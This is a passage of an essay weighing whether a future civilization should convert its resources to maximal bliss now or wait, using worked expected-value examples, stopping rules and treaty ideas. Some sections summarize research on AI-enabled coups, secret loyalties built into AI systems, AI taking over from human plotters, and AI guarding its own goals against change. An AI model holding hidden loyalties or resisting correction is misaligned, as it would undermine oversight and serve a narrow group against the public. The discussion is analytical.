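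A small chance of cruelty raises the threshold only moderately. If untrustworthy holders waste nearly everything nine times in ten and cause the worst outcome the tenth time, the average bad result is worth −1, and the level of trust needed to justify waiting rises from 60% to about 64%.

A civilization could also rule out the worst uses in advance. If it could reliably prevent the −100 outcome and leave only the waste, the required trust would fall from 82% to 60%. DiGiovanni points out that most moral views agree on preventing severe suffering but disagree about what is good, so few people would regret such a ban on reflection. But the ban has to last, which troubles people who want to keep the future free. One reader of Nate Soares's *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022) accepts that preserving freedom preserves the possibility of torture. This reader most dreads being offered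 a button that would end suffering but also permanently impose the reader's own opinions about what makes life go well.

### Present deciders need trust too

These thresholds are too demanding because they compare an uncertain later decision with a conversion that goes exactly as planned. Whoever converts now could also be greedy, cruel or careless. Let *p* be the probability that present deciders would faithfully carry out the conversion that looks best today. Converting now is then worth 64*p* + *B*(1 − *p*), and the table shows the result when *p* is 70%.

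| Value if the deciders fail | Converting now, trust 70% | Waiting, trust 70% | Later trust at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 53.8 | 79 | 34% |
| 10 | 47.8 | 73 | 42% |
| −100 | 14.8 | 40 | 57% |

For waiting to be better, later deciders now need to be only 49%, 60% or 82% as likely as present ones to act well. If the two groups are equally likely to act well, waiting is better by 36 points multiplied by that likelihood, however terrible the consequences of failure. General doubts about human nature therefore don't justify converting early. The hedonist needs a reason to think that later people will be considerably less likely to act well than her contemporaries.

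She might also argue that later failures will be worse because later rulers will have more powerful tools. If a failed conversion now only wastes the resources (10 points), while a later failure leads to the −100 outcome, later deciders have to be about 74% trustworthy to match present ones at 70%.

In the last row of the table, where everyone is 70% trustworthy and failure is worth −100, staying diverse forever is worth 52 points, more than either alternative. A civilization with little trust in anyone would do best to make conversion impossible. But someone would have to enforce the ban for as long as the galaxies lasted, and a ruler willing to fill them with suffering would be unlikely to obey it.

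Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect later people to know more, reason better and coordinate better, and in a considerable fraction of futures to have better values. They note that every generation finds some of its ancestors' morals repugnant and its own obviously correct, which suggests that the present generation is more confident than it should be. Letting later people decide can be better even if they only partly share your values. Suppose you care about only one thing, and they divide their resources equally between it and two others. You would still do better to let them decide if they can produce more than three times as much of it from each unit of resources as you could.

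A group's readiness to convert at once is also a reason to distrust it. A group that was 60% confident that bliss was the right goal, and could safely wait, would wait, because waiting is worth more. One that goes ahead anyway is probably either overconfident or uninterested in being right. The average person alive today may be quite trustworthy, but would not be the one making this decision.

### Seizing power during the wait

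Anyone who could convert everything soon would already control nearly everything, and the quickest way to get such control is to seize it. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. The danger comes from systems that surpass the best human experts at things like weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. According to the paper's forum summary, even dictators are constrained today because they need soldiers and civil servants, and their orders fail when enough of these people refuse.

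Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could weaken this check. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build hard-to-detect secret loyalties into AI systems, so that systems working for a government serve someone else. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. The people most likely to attempt a coup are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. Forethought's summary warns that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

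A seizure of power differs from the disasters that set the hazard rate because the option to convert survives, but the new rulers hold it. Suppose the chance of a permanent seizure is 0.1% a year and the new rulers never act on what people have learned. With perfect learning, waiting up to about 722 years is better than a faithful conversion now if their rule is worth 30 points, but the limit falls to 198 years if it is worth −100.

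The yearly chance of a seizure of power is probably not constant. Davidson and colleagues tie the danger to the arrival of a technology, so most of the risk may fall within a few decades. If the chance of seizure is 30% in that period and zero afterwards, there is a 70% chance that the choice will be in trustworthy hands, whether the civilization waits a century or a million years. Hurrying would not help, because it would require building the same means of control that a usurper wants.

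A human coup might not leave humans in charge. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would make it very easy for AI systems with their own goals to take over, because the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to keep it in check.

One group could also take power without breaking any law. MacAskill points out in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company with a temporary lead in technology could claim enough unowned resources in the solar system to outgrow all its rivals and stay permanently richer, without attacking any of them. He suggests delaying large-scale claims in space. A new treaty might make travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. He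 thinks negotiators could add such a clause without much resistance, because few of them expect it to matter soon.

### Candidates for the later choice

Preventing anyone from seizing the choice leaves open who should make it. The table compares some candidates, using rough judgements of how much they would know, what would motivate them, who could hold them to account and how easily someone could capture them.

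| Who decides | Knowledge | Motive | Accountability | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A world authority | Can draw on everyone's | Only as good as its leaders' | Weak, as it has no rival | High, and everything is lost at once |
| Representative assemblies | Limited by members' time and attention | Mixed, and tied to voters now alive | Elections, while rulers still need voters | Lower, if members get advice from different sources |
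| Many owners who trade | Each knows her own aims best | Her own values, good or bad | Law and trading partners | Low for the whole, high for single shares |
| AI advisers | Potentially very high | Depends on their training | People can refuse the advice | High if one supplier serves everybody |
| AI deciders | Potentially very high | Fixed by their training | None, unless people can overrule them | Total, if training hides a loyalty |
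| No single decider | Scattered | Whatever competition rewards | None | Nothing to capture, but nothing to stop a usurper |

A world authority could emerge without anyone founding it. MacAskill imagines one project building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, well before its rivals. The project must decide whose instructions the system follows, and the obvious answer is its own governing board. If the system's labour soon makes up more than 99% of the economy, the board governs the world in practice. The board might give power away, for instance by handing the system to political leaders, but that too would be its decision. MacAskill therefore prefers a project run by several countries, even if only the United States and a few allies, or else by a single country in which power is widely distributed.

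Sharing a decision among several people protects it only if they are hard to corrupt together. Suppose a plotter has a 20% chance of capturing a sole ruler. If she has the same chance of capturing each member of a nine-member council, and each capture is independent of the others, she has only about a 2% chance of capturing a majority. But if all nine take advice from the same AI system, she needs to corrupt only that system, and her chance returns to 20% if the system is as easy to corrupt as one person. This is why Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and companies to share their most advanced systems with multiple parties and test them for secret loyalties.

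Elections hold assemblies to account only while rulers depend on public support. MacAskill thinks even democratic countries could become autocratic once neither their economies nor their armies need human labour. He suggests giving citizens their own superintelligent advisers to help them work out how to keep power distributed. The electorate also excludes most of those whom conversion would affect. As DiGiovanni says of slavery, an institution can cause enormous suffering without anyone intending it, because the people who benefit give no moral weight to the victims. An assembly fully accountable to its voters could treat digital minds the same way.

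Dividing ownership among many people spreads the risk of bad decisions, but it doesn't by itself raise the expected value of the outcome. Suppose the outcome is worth 100 points if everything is used well and 10 if everything is wasted. If 80% of a thousand equal owners use their shares well and the rest waste theirs, the result is worth 82 points. A world authority with an 80% chance of using everything well, and a 20% chance of wasting it, would also produce 82 points on average. Divided ownership has a higher expected value if owners are harder to capture than an authority, or if careless owners can see what the others have done and copy it.

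Ownership also lets the worst people do as they like with their shares. Gloor mentions a distorted kind of libertarianism in which everyone, including a few sadists, receives an astronomical amount of resources. Suppose 1% of resources go to sadists, who cause suffering as intense as the bliss elsewhere. If suffering and happiness count equally, the total is still 98% of what it would be if the sadists' share also produced bliss. Gloor thinks a view clearly gives priority to preventing suffering if it weighs extreme suffering about a hundred times as heavily as the best happiness. On such a view, the sadists' 1% cancels all the good in the other 99%. Laws can reduce the damage. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that if 5% of a society wanted to torment some group and 95% objected, usually fewer than 5% would succeed.

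Trade is also difficult because owners with very different values must be able to rely on each other. The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed a "pareto-topia", a future from which every party gains. A contributor to the forum discussion *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique of The expected value* likes the idea but doubts that any stable mechanism would stop a race to the bottom when people trade off fundamentally different values. Some owners might also gain by making threats. Gloor fears that an AI with hostile aims might threaten to do things that human values condemn, to make an AI that shares those values give up its resources. An owner who cared only about her own goals could use the same tactic against compassionate neighbours.

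People also differ in how much they gain from sharing power. MacAskill argues that a leading country should commit to sharing it, because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. That is true for people who want a comfortable life, because the last fifth hardly matters to them. For a hedonist who values each additional galaxy as much as the one before, the two options are worth the same. So the people most eager to convert the universe into what they value would gain the least from a compromise.

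AI systems might know far more than any assembly, but DiGiovanni explains why a decision to put them in charge would be hard to revisit. An AI that evaluates plans by its current goals will generally try to keep those goals and make sure that its successors share them. He also describes how a small error could be worse than a large one. An AI that ignores suffering would have no reason to maximize it, but an AI trained to care about suffering, with one mistake in how it cares, might try to increase it. Gloor concludes that early designs should not attempt to capture human values completely, and he prefers systems that people can correct while there is still time to notice a flaw. An AI that only advises can be as mistaken as one that decides, but people who are free to ignore its advice can limit the consequences.

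If nobody decides, groups will compete, and those that spread fastest will take most of the resources. Alternatively, several assemblies could set limits, owners could act freely within them, and everyone could take advice from rival suppliers. This arrangement depends less than the other arrangements on any one party's good character. It would also be slow, which matters mainly if it prolongs a period of danger.

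### Handing the choice to a process

All these arrangements assume that somebody sets them up fairly. Soares addresses the people who might have to do so. He expects that humanity will survive the arrival of advanced AI only if a small group does something drastic to stop everyone else from causing a catastrophe with it. But he thinks it morally imperative that the group not decide how the future goes. He says its members should first end the immediate danger, then leave that decision to a healthy process that allows for moral growth. To show why such growth matters, he asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their moral code for all time.

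The process need not be democratic in any ordinary sense. Soares expects committees to do badly, judging by existing ones, and he dismisses a single binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future. He favours indirect methods, the best known of which is coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, then act on that. He guesses that applying it to himself alone would give nearly the same result as applying it to all humanity, because on reflection he would want humanity to choose for itself.

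Soares is optimistic that capable people would hand over power. He argues that anyone competent enough to make advanced AI safe will probably also have the good sense not to impose their own opinions, and he says the serious researchers he knows are all trying to avoid doing so. This is some evidence about those researchers, but much weaker evidence about whoever ends up in charge, who might be a general or an executive. He also claims that it should not matter who does the job, which assumes that different people would reach the same conclusions after ideal reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that they would.

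Other critics dispute the premise that a small group must act at all. One reader calls planning for such action dangerous, since nobody yet knows whether countries could manage the transition together. The reader notes that Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968 and governments signed one in 1972. The New START treaty on nuclear arms took about two years to negotiate. Rob Bensinger, who helped Soares edit the essay, thinks AI could go from matching top scientists to leaving them far behind in one to five years, which is too short for institutions that need decades to build consensus.

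If Bensinger is right, some small group will have to be trusted, but it would need less trust than a group that wanted to convert the universe early. It needs the restraint to make the world safe and then step back, but it can be wrong about the best use of a galaxy without doing any harm. Within a few years, outsiders could also see whether it had given up its exclusive systems and let others inspect them. They could not check in the same way whether a group that had converted the universe had picked the right theory of value.

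## Converting in stages, and when to stop waiting

If a civilization converted the whole universe, nobody could check afterwards whether the civilization had chosen the right theory of value, so it seems prudent not to convert everything at once. A civilization could convert a tenth of its resources and deliberate about the rest, try out hedonium in one star system, or wait five hundred years and act on whatever people believe then.

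In the example, however, splitting the resources only averages the two outcomes. If reflection is 80% accurate, waiting is worth 83.2 points and converting at once is worth 64, so a civilization that converts half now and waits with the rest gets 73.6.

This result depends on the assumptions that value grows in proportion to resources and that converting one part has no effect on the rest. If either assumption fails, converting a part can be the better policy.

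### Diminishing returns

Suppose a quarter of the resources were enough to achieve half of the possible gain under each theory. If the civilization converts a share *x*, the outcome is worth 20 + 80√*x* if bliss is best and 10 + 90√(1 − *x*) if variety is best. Converting everything or nothing gives the same payoffs as before, but the expected value is now 16 + 48√*x* + 36√(1 − *x*). This peaks at 76 points when the civilization converts 64% of its resources, compared with 64 points for converting everything and 52 for converting nothing.

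Those figures apply to a civilization that has to choose once and for all. If it can first wait for reflection that is 80% accurate, its credence in bliss will either rise to about 86%, in which case it should convert about 97% of its resources, or fall to about 27%, in which case it should convert 10%. Since it will convert at least 10% either way, it can convert that much today without departing from its later plan. If reflection were perfect, no amount would be safe to convert early, because a civilization that learned variety was best would convert nothing. So the less accurate people expect reflection to be, the more they can safely convert at the start.

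This reasoning won't persuade a total hedonist, who values the last galaxy of bliss as much as the first. Even on the Saturation View, returns may diminish noticeably only at an enormous scale. If returns diminish for variety but not for bliss, a civilization choosing once and for all would still split, 86% for bliss and 14% for variety. But no share would be safe to convert early, because a civilization that came to favour variety would want to convert nothing.

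### Trials that teach

If reflection is 80% accurate, converting 1% of resources as a trial loses about 0.19 points, while each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.84. The trial is therefore worthwhile if it raises accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point. A trial that used a tenth of all resources would have to raise it by about 2.5 percentage points.

How large a trial should be depends on how much more a planner would learn from a larger one. Freeman's model, which Fisher and Hanemann discuss, assumes that she learns nothing if she develops no land and everything if she develops any, so she should develop the smallest amount that provides the information. Fisher and Hanemann say that if learning increases more gradually with the area developed, an intermediate amount may be best.

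People could also run a trial to find out whether conversion is reversible. Fisher and Krutilla credit Viscusi and Zeckhauser with showing in 1976 that it can make sense to develop something to learn this. A civilization could convert an asteroid and then try to restore it. The more it could restore, the weaker the case for waiting would be.

Trials could reveal faults in a design, though it is harder to see how they could show that bliss matters more than anything else. The chance of finding faults is a good reason to convert in stages even after people have settled the ethical question. Suppose everyone knows that bliss is best, but there is a one-in-five chance that the engineers' version is faulty and worth only 10 points instead of 100. Converting everything at once is worth 82 points on average. If the civilization converts a tenth first and corrects any fault before converting the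 rest, the average is 98.2.

Converting in stages works only if faults show up in time and stay where they started. Fisher and Krutilla describe cases where they do not. The chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators escape mostly after people scrap the machines, and the resulting skin cancers appear later still, so an experimenter would learn the result long after doing the damage. Carbon dioxide can't be tested on one part of the atmosphere because it spreads to the rest. Galaxies are much better separated, but some faults in hedonium might take a million years to appear, and even a small trial could affect everyone if it changed the opinions or the power of the people who decide about the rest.

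Fisher and Krutilla suggest dividing a large tract into areas, ranking them by how suitable they are for development, and developing them in that order until the next one is not worth developing. This assumes that the value of developing one area does not depend on what happens to the others. A civilization might put first in its ranking the resources it cannot save, such as starlight it has no means of storing. It gains nothing by waiting to use these, so it should use them immediately for whatever looks best.

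### Insurance, and choices that do not keep

In the proportional example, a hedonist gains nothing by converting a tenth now as insurance against losing the option later, unless the converted part makes the rest safer. She only secures the same average of 64 points on that tenth. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the civilization will still be able to convert when it has learned the answer, which makes waiting with perfect learning worth 88 points. Converting 5% now loses 1.2 points. It makes up for this if it raises that chance to about 78%, perhaps by keeping engineers in practice and giving people who favour conversion a community of their own. But it could lower the chance if the sight of hedonium frightened everyone else into banning it.

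An argument for waiting can easily overlook the chance of losing the option. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, criticizes the claim that if we don't act now, we can still act later. The benefits of a good action often shrink gradually with delay, and sometimes the opportunity disappears. A campaigner who postpones her proposal to a government may miss the only time when officials would have listened. Waiting may also change the choice itself. If a civilization's people scattered while it waited, each settlement would face its own decision.

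MichaelA argues that delay can be better than acting now only if we expect to be better informed later or expect the action to become more beneficial. He thinks we usually will be better informed, but how much better varies a great deal, and the gain has to outweigh what we lose by delaying.

### A rule for stopping

The worked example makes it possible to say when the gain is large enough. A civilization that follows reflection of accuracy *a* gets 16 + 84*a* points. Suppose another century would raise the accuracy to *b* but lose a fraction *l* of the total value through disasters and waste. The civilization should wait for that century if

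(1 − *l*)(16 + 84*b*) > 16 + 84*a*

At 80% accuracy, the right-hand side is 83.2. Raising accuracy to 81% increases it to 84.04, and a 1% loss of survival brings it back to about 83.2 (84.04 × 0.99). So one more point of accuracy makes up for almost exactly a one-point drop in the chance of survival. Making up for a 1% loss takes about 0.8 points at 60% accuracy and about 1.15 at 95%, because the civilization has more to lose when its accuracy is higher.

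To see when a civilization should stop waiting, consider an invented example in which reflection starts at 60% accuracy, can never exceed 95%, and closes a fifth of the remaining gap each century.

| Value lost per century | Best time to stop | Accuracy by then | Value after losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | after 1,900 years | 94% | 93.6 |
| 1% | after 900 years | 90% | 83.9 |
| 5% | after 200 years | 73% | 69.5 |
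| 10% | at once | 60% | 66.4 |

Cutting the loss from waiting from 1% per century to 0.1% only about doubles the best waiting time, because by then there is little left to learn. Energy and galaxies are lost too slowly to affect any row. So MacAskill's 10,000 years would make sense only if people learned much more slowly than assumed here, or if new questions worth the time kept appearing.

### Stopping too early or too late

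A civilization that compares stopping now only with waiting one more century can stop waiting far too soon. Suppose accuracy stays at 60% for two centuries while people build universities and courts, then jumps to 80% in the third, and each century of delay loses 1% of the value. Waiting one century would lower the value from 66.4 points to 65.7, so the civilization stops waiting, even though waiting three centuries would have raised the value to 80.7.

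Mathematicians call the short-sighted test the one-stage look-ahead rule. According to *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, it is the best possible rule in monotone problems, where once the test for stopping is met, it stays met at every later stage. Without a deadline, some further conditions must also hold. The learning curve behind the table gives a monotone problem, but a curve with a late jump does not. A theorem that Irle proved in 1980, restated in *A forward algorithm for solving optimal stopping problems*, implies that the short-sighted rule never stops later than the best rule. It can therefore err only by stopping too early, and a civilization can reduce that error by looking several centuries ahead.

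People might also stop waiting too late. Another century of debate could always settle some open question, whereas the chance of disaster is hard to see until it happens. Most people may also dislike committing themselves. The OECD describes a 2008 survey by Corrigan, Kling and Zhao about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. They estimated that respondents would need compensation for having the improvement immediately instead of waiting a year to learn more about its value, and that this compensation was more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvement on average. This is weak evidence about whole civilizations, since only 158 people took part and some of them may have had good reasons to wait. A study of Costa Rican forests, also cited by the OECD, found that the value of waiting for information justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation,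 such as how much the rest of the world benefits from the forests.

Nobody can directly measure the accuracy of moral reflection, so people have to guess where they are on the curve. If they believe they have reached 95% when they are only at 70%, they will stop too early. Accuracy can also fall. A reader of MacAskill's summary *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* fears that persuasion by AI systems will replace human debate and destroy whatever has allowed people to make moral progress. If accuracy fell from 80% to 75% in a century, the civilization would lose 4.2 points, about as much as it would lose from a 5% chance of total disaster.

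Small mistakes of timing do little harm. At a loss of 1% per century, the best result is 83.9 points, from waiting 900 years. Waiting 400 years gives 80.5 points, and waiting 1,400 years gives 82.1. But a civilization that never stopped waiting would be worse off after about 4,000 years than if it had converted at the start. So it doesn't need to find the exact date, as long as there is some occasion on which people have to ask whether to keep waiting.

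### Claiming resources without using them

While it waits, a civilization could collect matter and energy and store them, which would avoid most of the physical waste. The main difficulty is that a temporary claim looks just like a permanent one. MacAskill expects that by default whoever takes resources in space first will keep them indefinitely, which he calls "seizers keepers". If one country's machines gathered the asteroids on behalf of humanity, other countries would have to trust that it was doing so for everyone, and they might well race to gather their own.

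Storing galaxies also means travelling to them. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) argues that settlement may keep spreading on its own once people reach other stars. He lists dangers that could destroy a whole galactic civilization, including self-replicating machines, strange matter (a hypothetical substance that might turn ordinary matter into more of itself on contact) and vacuum decay (a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light). He thinks that with many independent groups and enough time, somebody will almost inevitably set off one of these unless an extremely effective system of government covers them all.

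The arithmetic supports him if his premises hold. Suppose each settlement has a one-in-a-million chance per century of causing such a disaster, independently of the others. With 100,000 settlements, the chance is nearly 10% per century, and at that rate the table above gives no reason to wait. Nobody knows how likely any of these disasters is, and some may be physically impossible. The danger would be much smaller if the machines that claimed the galaxies carried nobody capable of such work and only stood guard until further instructions arrived.

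Present inhabitants also give something up when they live modestly so that a later generation can choose. If bliss turns out to be best, the future loses little from the delay, but the people who saved may have had poorer lives because of it.

### Delaying settlement

A civilization could instead agree to stay near home, which would lose almost nothing physically even over 10,000 years. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill writes that governments could add a clause to a treaty, ban ownership of certain resources, sign looser accords or encourage a norm. The rules could take effect only if, for example, the space economy grew to 1% of the Earth's. A ban on travel beyond the solar system could exempt voyages that inspectors had verified as scientific.

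He also points out that existing law is unprepared for space settlement. The Outer Space Treaty refers repeatedly to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as though the Moon mattered most, and it is unclear which private uses of space would violate it. By the time negotiators take large-scale settlement seriously, they may have only a few years left to reach an agreement. MacAskill thinks the world probably won't choose to delay, so he also wants people to work out how to allocate resources fairly if it doesn't.

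One group that refuses to wait could defeat the arrangement, so someone would have to be able to stop its ships. A civilization that stays in one place is also easier to destroy, which is why Ord wants independent settlements. He and JordanStone may both be right, because they have different disasters in mind. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each settlement has a 1% chance per century of dying out in a local disaster and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that destroys them all. With one settlement, the civilization has about a 1% chance per century of being destroyed. With three, the chance is about four in a million, and each further settlement adds more risk than it removes. On these assumptions, the civilization should found a few colonies under common rules and put off the rest. Real local disasters would not be fully independent, so it might want more than three,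 but still far fewer than there are stars.

### Laws that lapse unless people renew them

Agreements like these would be easier to accept if they were temporary. MacAskill proposes that any major new law or institution should end after a fixed time unless people reauthorize it. Thomas Jefferson went further in a letter to James Madison, arguing that no society can make a perpetual law, because the earth belongs to the living, and that every law naturally expires after 19 years.

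Governments founded Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, under interim agreements. They began to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and these came into force four years later. According to MacAskill, the temporary terms made countries other than the United States more willing to join. He thinks the approach suits questions that nobody yet has the wisdom to decide, such as how people should use resources in space.

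MacAskill mentions that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. If digital minds thought a thousand times faster than we do, Jefferson's 19 years would feel to them like 19,000. For people who live at our speed, frequent renewals are risky because each vote could fail. If a civilization renewed its protections every 19 years and each vote had a 99% chance of succeeding, the protections would have about a 59% chance of lasting a thousand years and about a 0.5% chance of lasting ten thousand. If a single failed vote led to a scramble that destroyed the option, the renewals would add a risk of about 5% per century. Longer terms would reduce this risk, and so would allowing several attempts at each renewal.

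It also matters what happens when nobody acts. The American Wilderness Act of 1964 protected certain lands but left them open to mineral exploration for about twenty years. Writing in 1983, as the deadline approached, Fisher and Krutilla reported very intense interest from the extractive industries in entering the land before exploration closed, and a vigorous campaign to remove the deadline. Any deadline gives lobbyists a date to work toward, but here, if Congress did nothing, the land would become more protected, and a later Congress could still reverse that. A ban on conversion that lapsed by accident would be far worse, because somebody could do something permanent before it was restored. If either the ban or the permission to convert has to expire, a civilization should let the permission expire and vote regularly on whether to grant it again.

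Temporary laws can also survive when they come up for renewal. Many people regarded the Endangered Species Act of 1973 as a blank check for regulators, yet in 1982 Congress renewed it for three years by a large majority and with only minor changes. Fisher and Krutilla suggest this was because the harm to business that opponents had predicted had mostly not occurred.

### Reserves and archives

When the civilization converts, it can leave some of its resources as they are. Fisher and Krutilla use Yellowstone National Park as an example. Congress could open the park to geothermal power companies at any time, but no one could restore Old Faithful after the companies had drained the hot water beneath it. Keeping such a reserve means going without the power it could produce in the meantime.

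Suppose that, in the example, reflection with 80% accuracy has favoured bliss, so the civilization is about 86% confident in it. Each unit of resources is then worth about 87 points if converted and 31 if left diverse. Keeping a 3% reserve diverse loses about 1.7 points. The chance that conversion is a mistake carries an expected loss of about 13 points. So the reserve is worthwhile if the people who live on it could be expected to recover more than about 13% of that loss by continuing to think and having the power to act. If they couldn't influence anything outside the reserve, the case for it would have to rest on diminishing returns.

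An archive would use hardly any resources, but even good records could not easily restore the surroundings of what they described. Fisher and Krutilla point out that if engineers remove a dam that turned out to be a mistake, the valley behind it is full of silt and will support different plants and animals than it did before. A cleared forest may need centuries to recover, and some of its animals may never return.

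Some visitors would be satisfied with a restored valley, while others would want the original, as a collector wants a genuine painting. People would probably disagree about revived cultures in the same way. If people believed an archive would let them undo most of a mistaken conversion, they would convert sooner. They should therefore test the archive before converting, by reviving something from it and asking those who remember the original what is missing.
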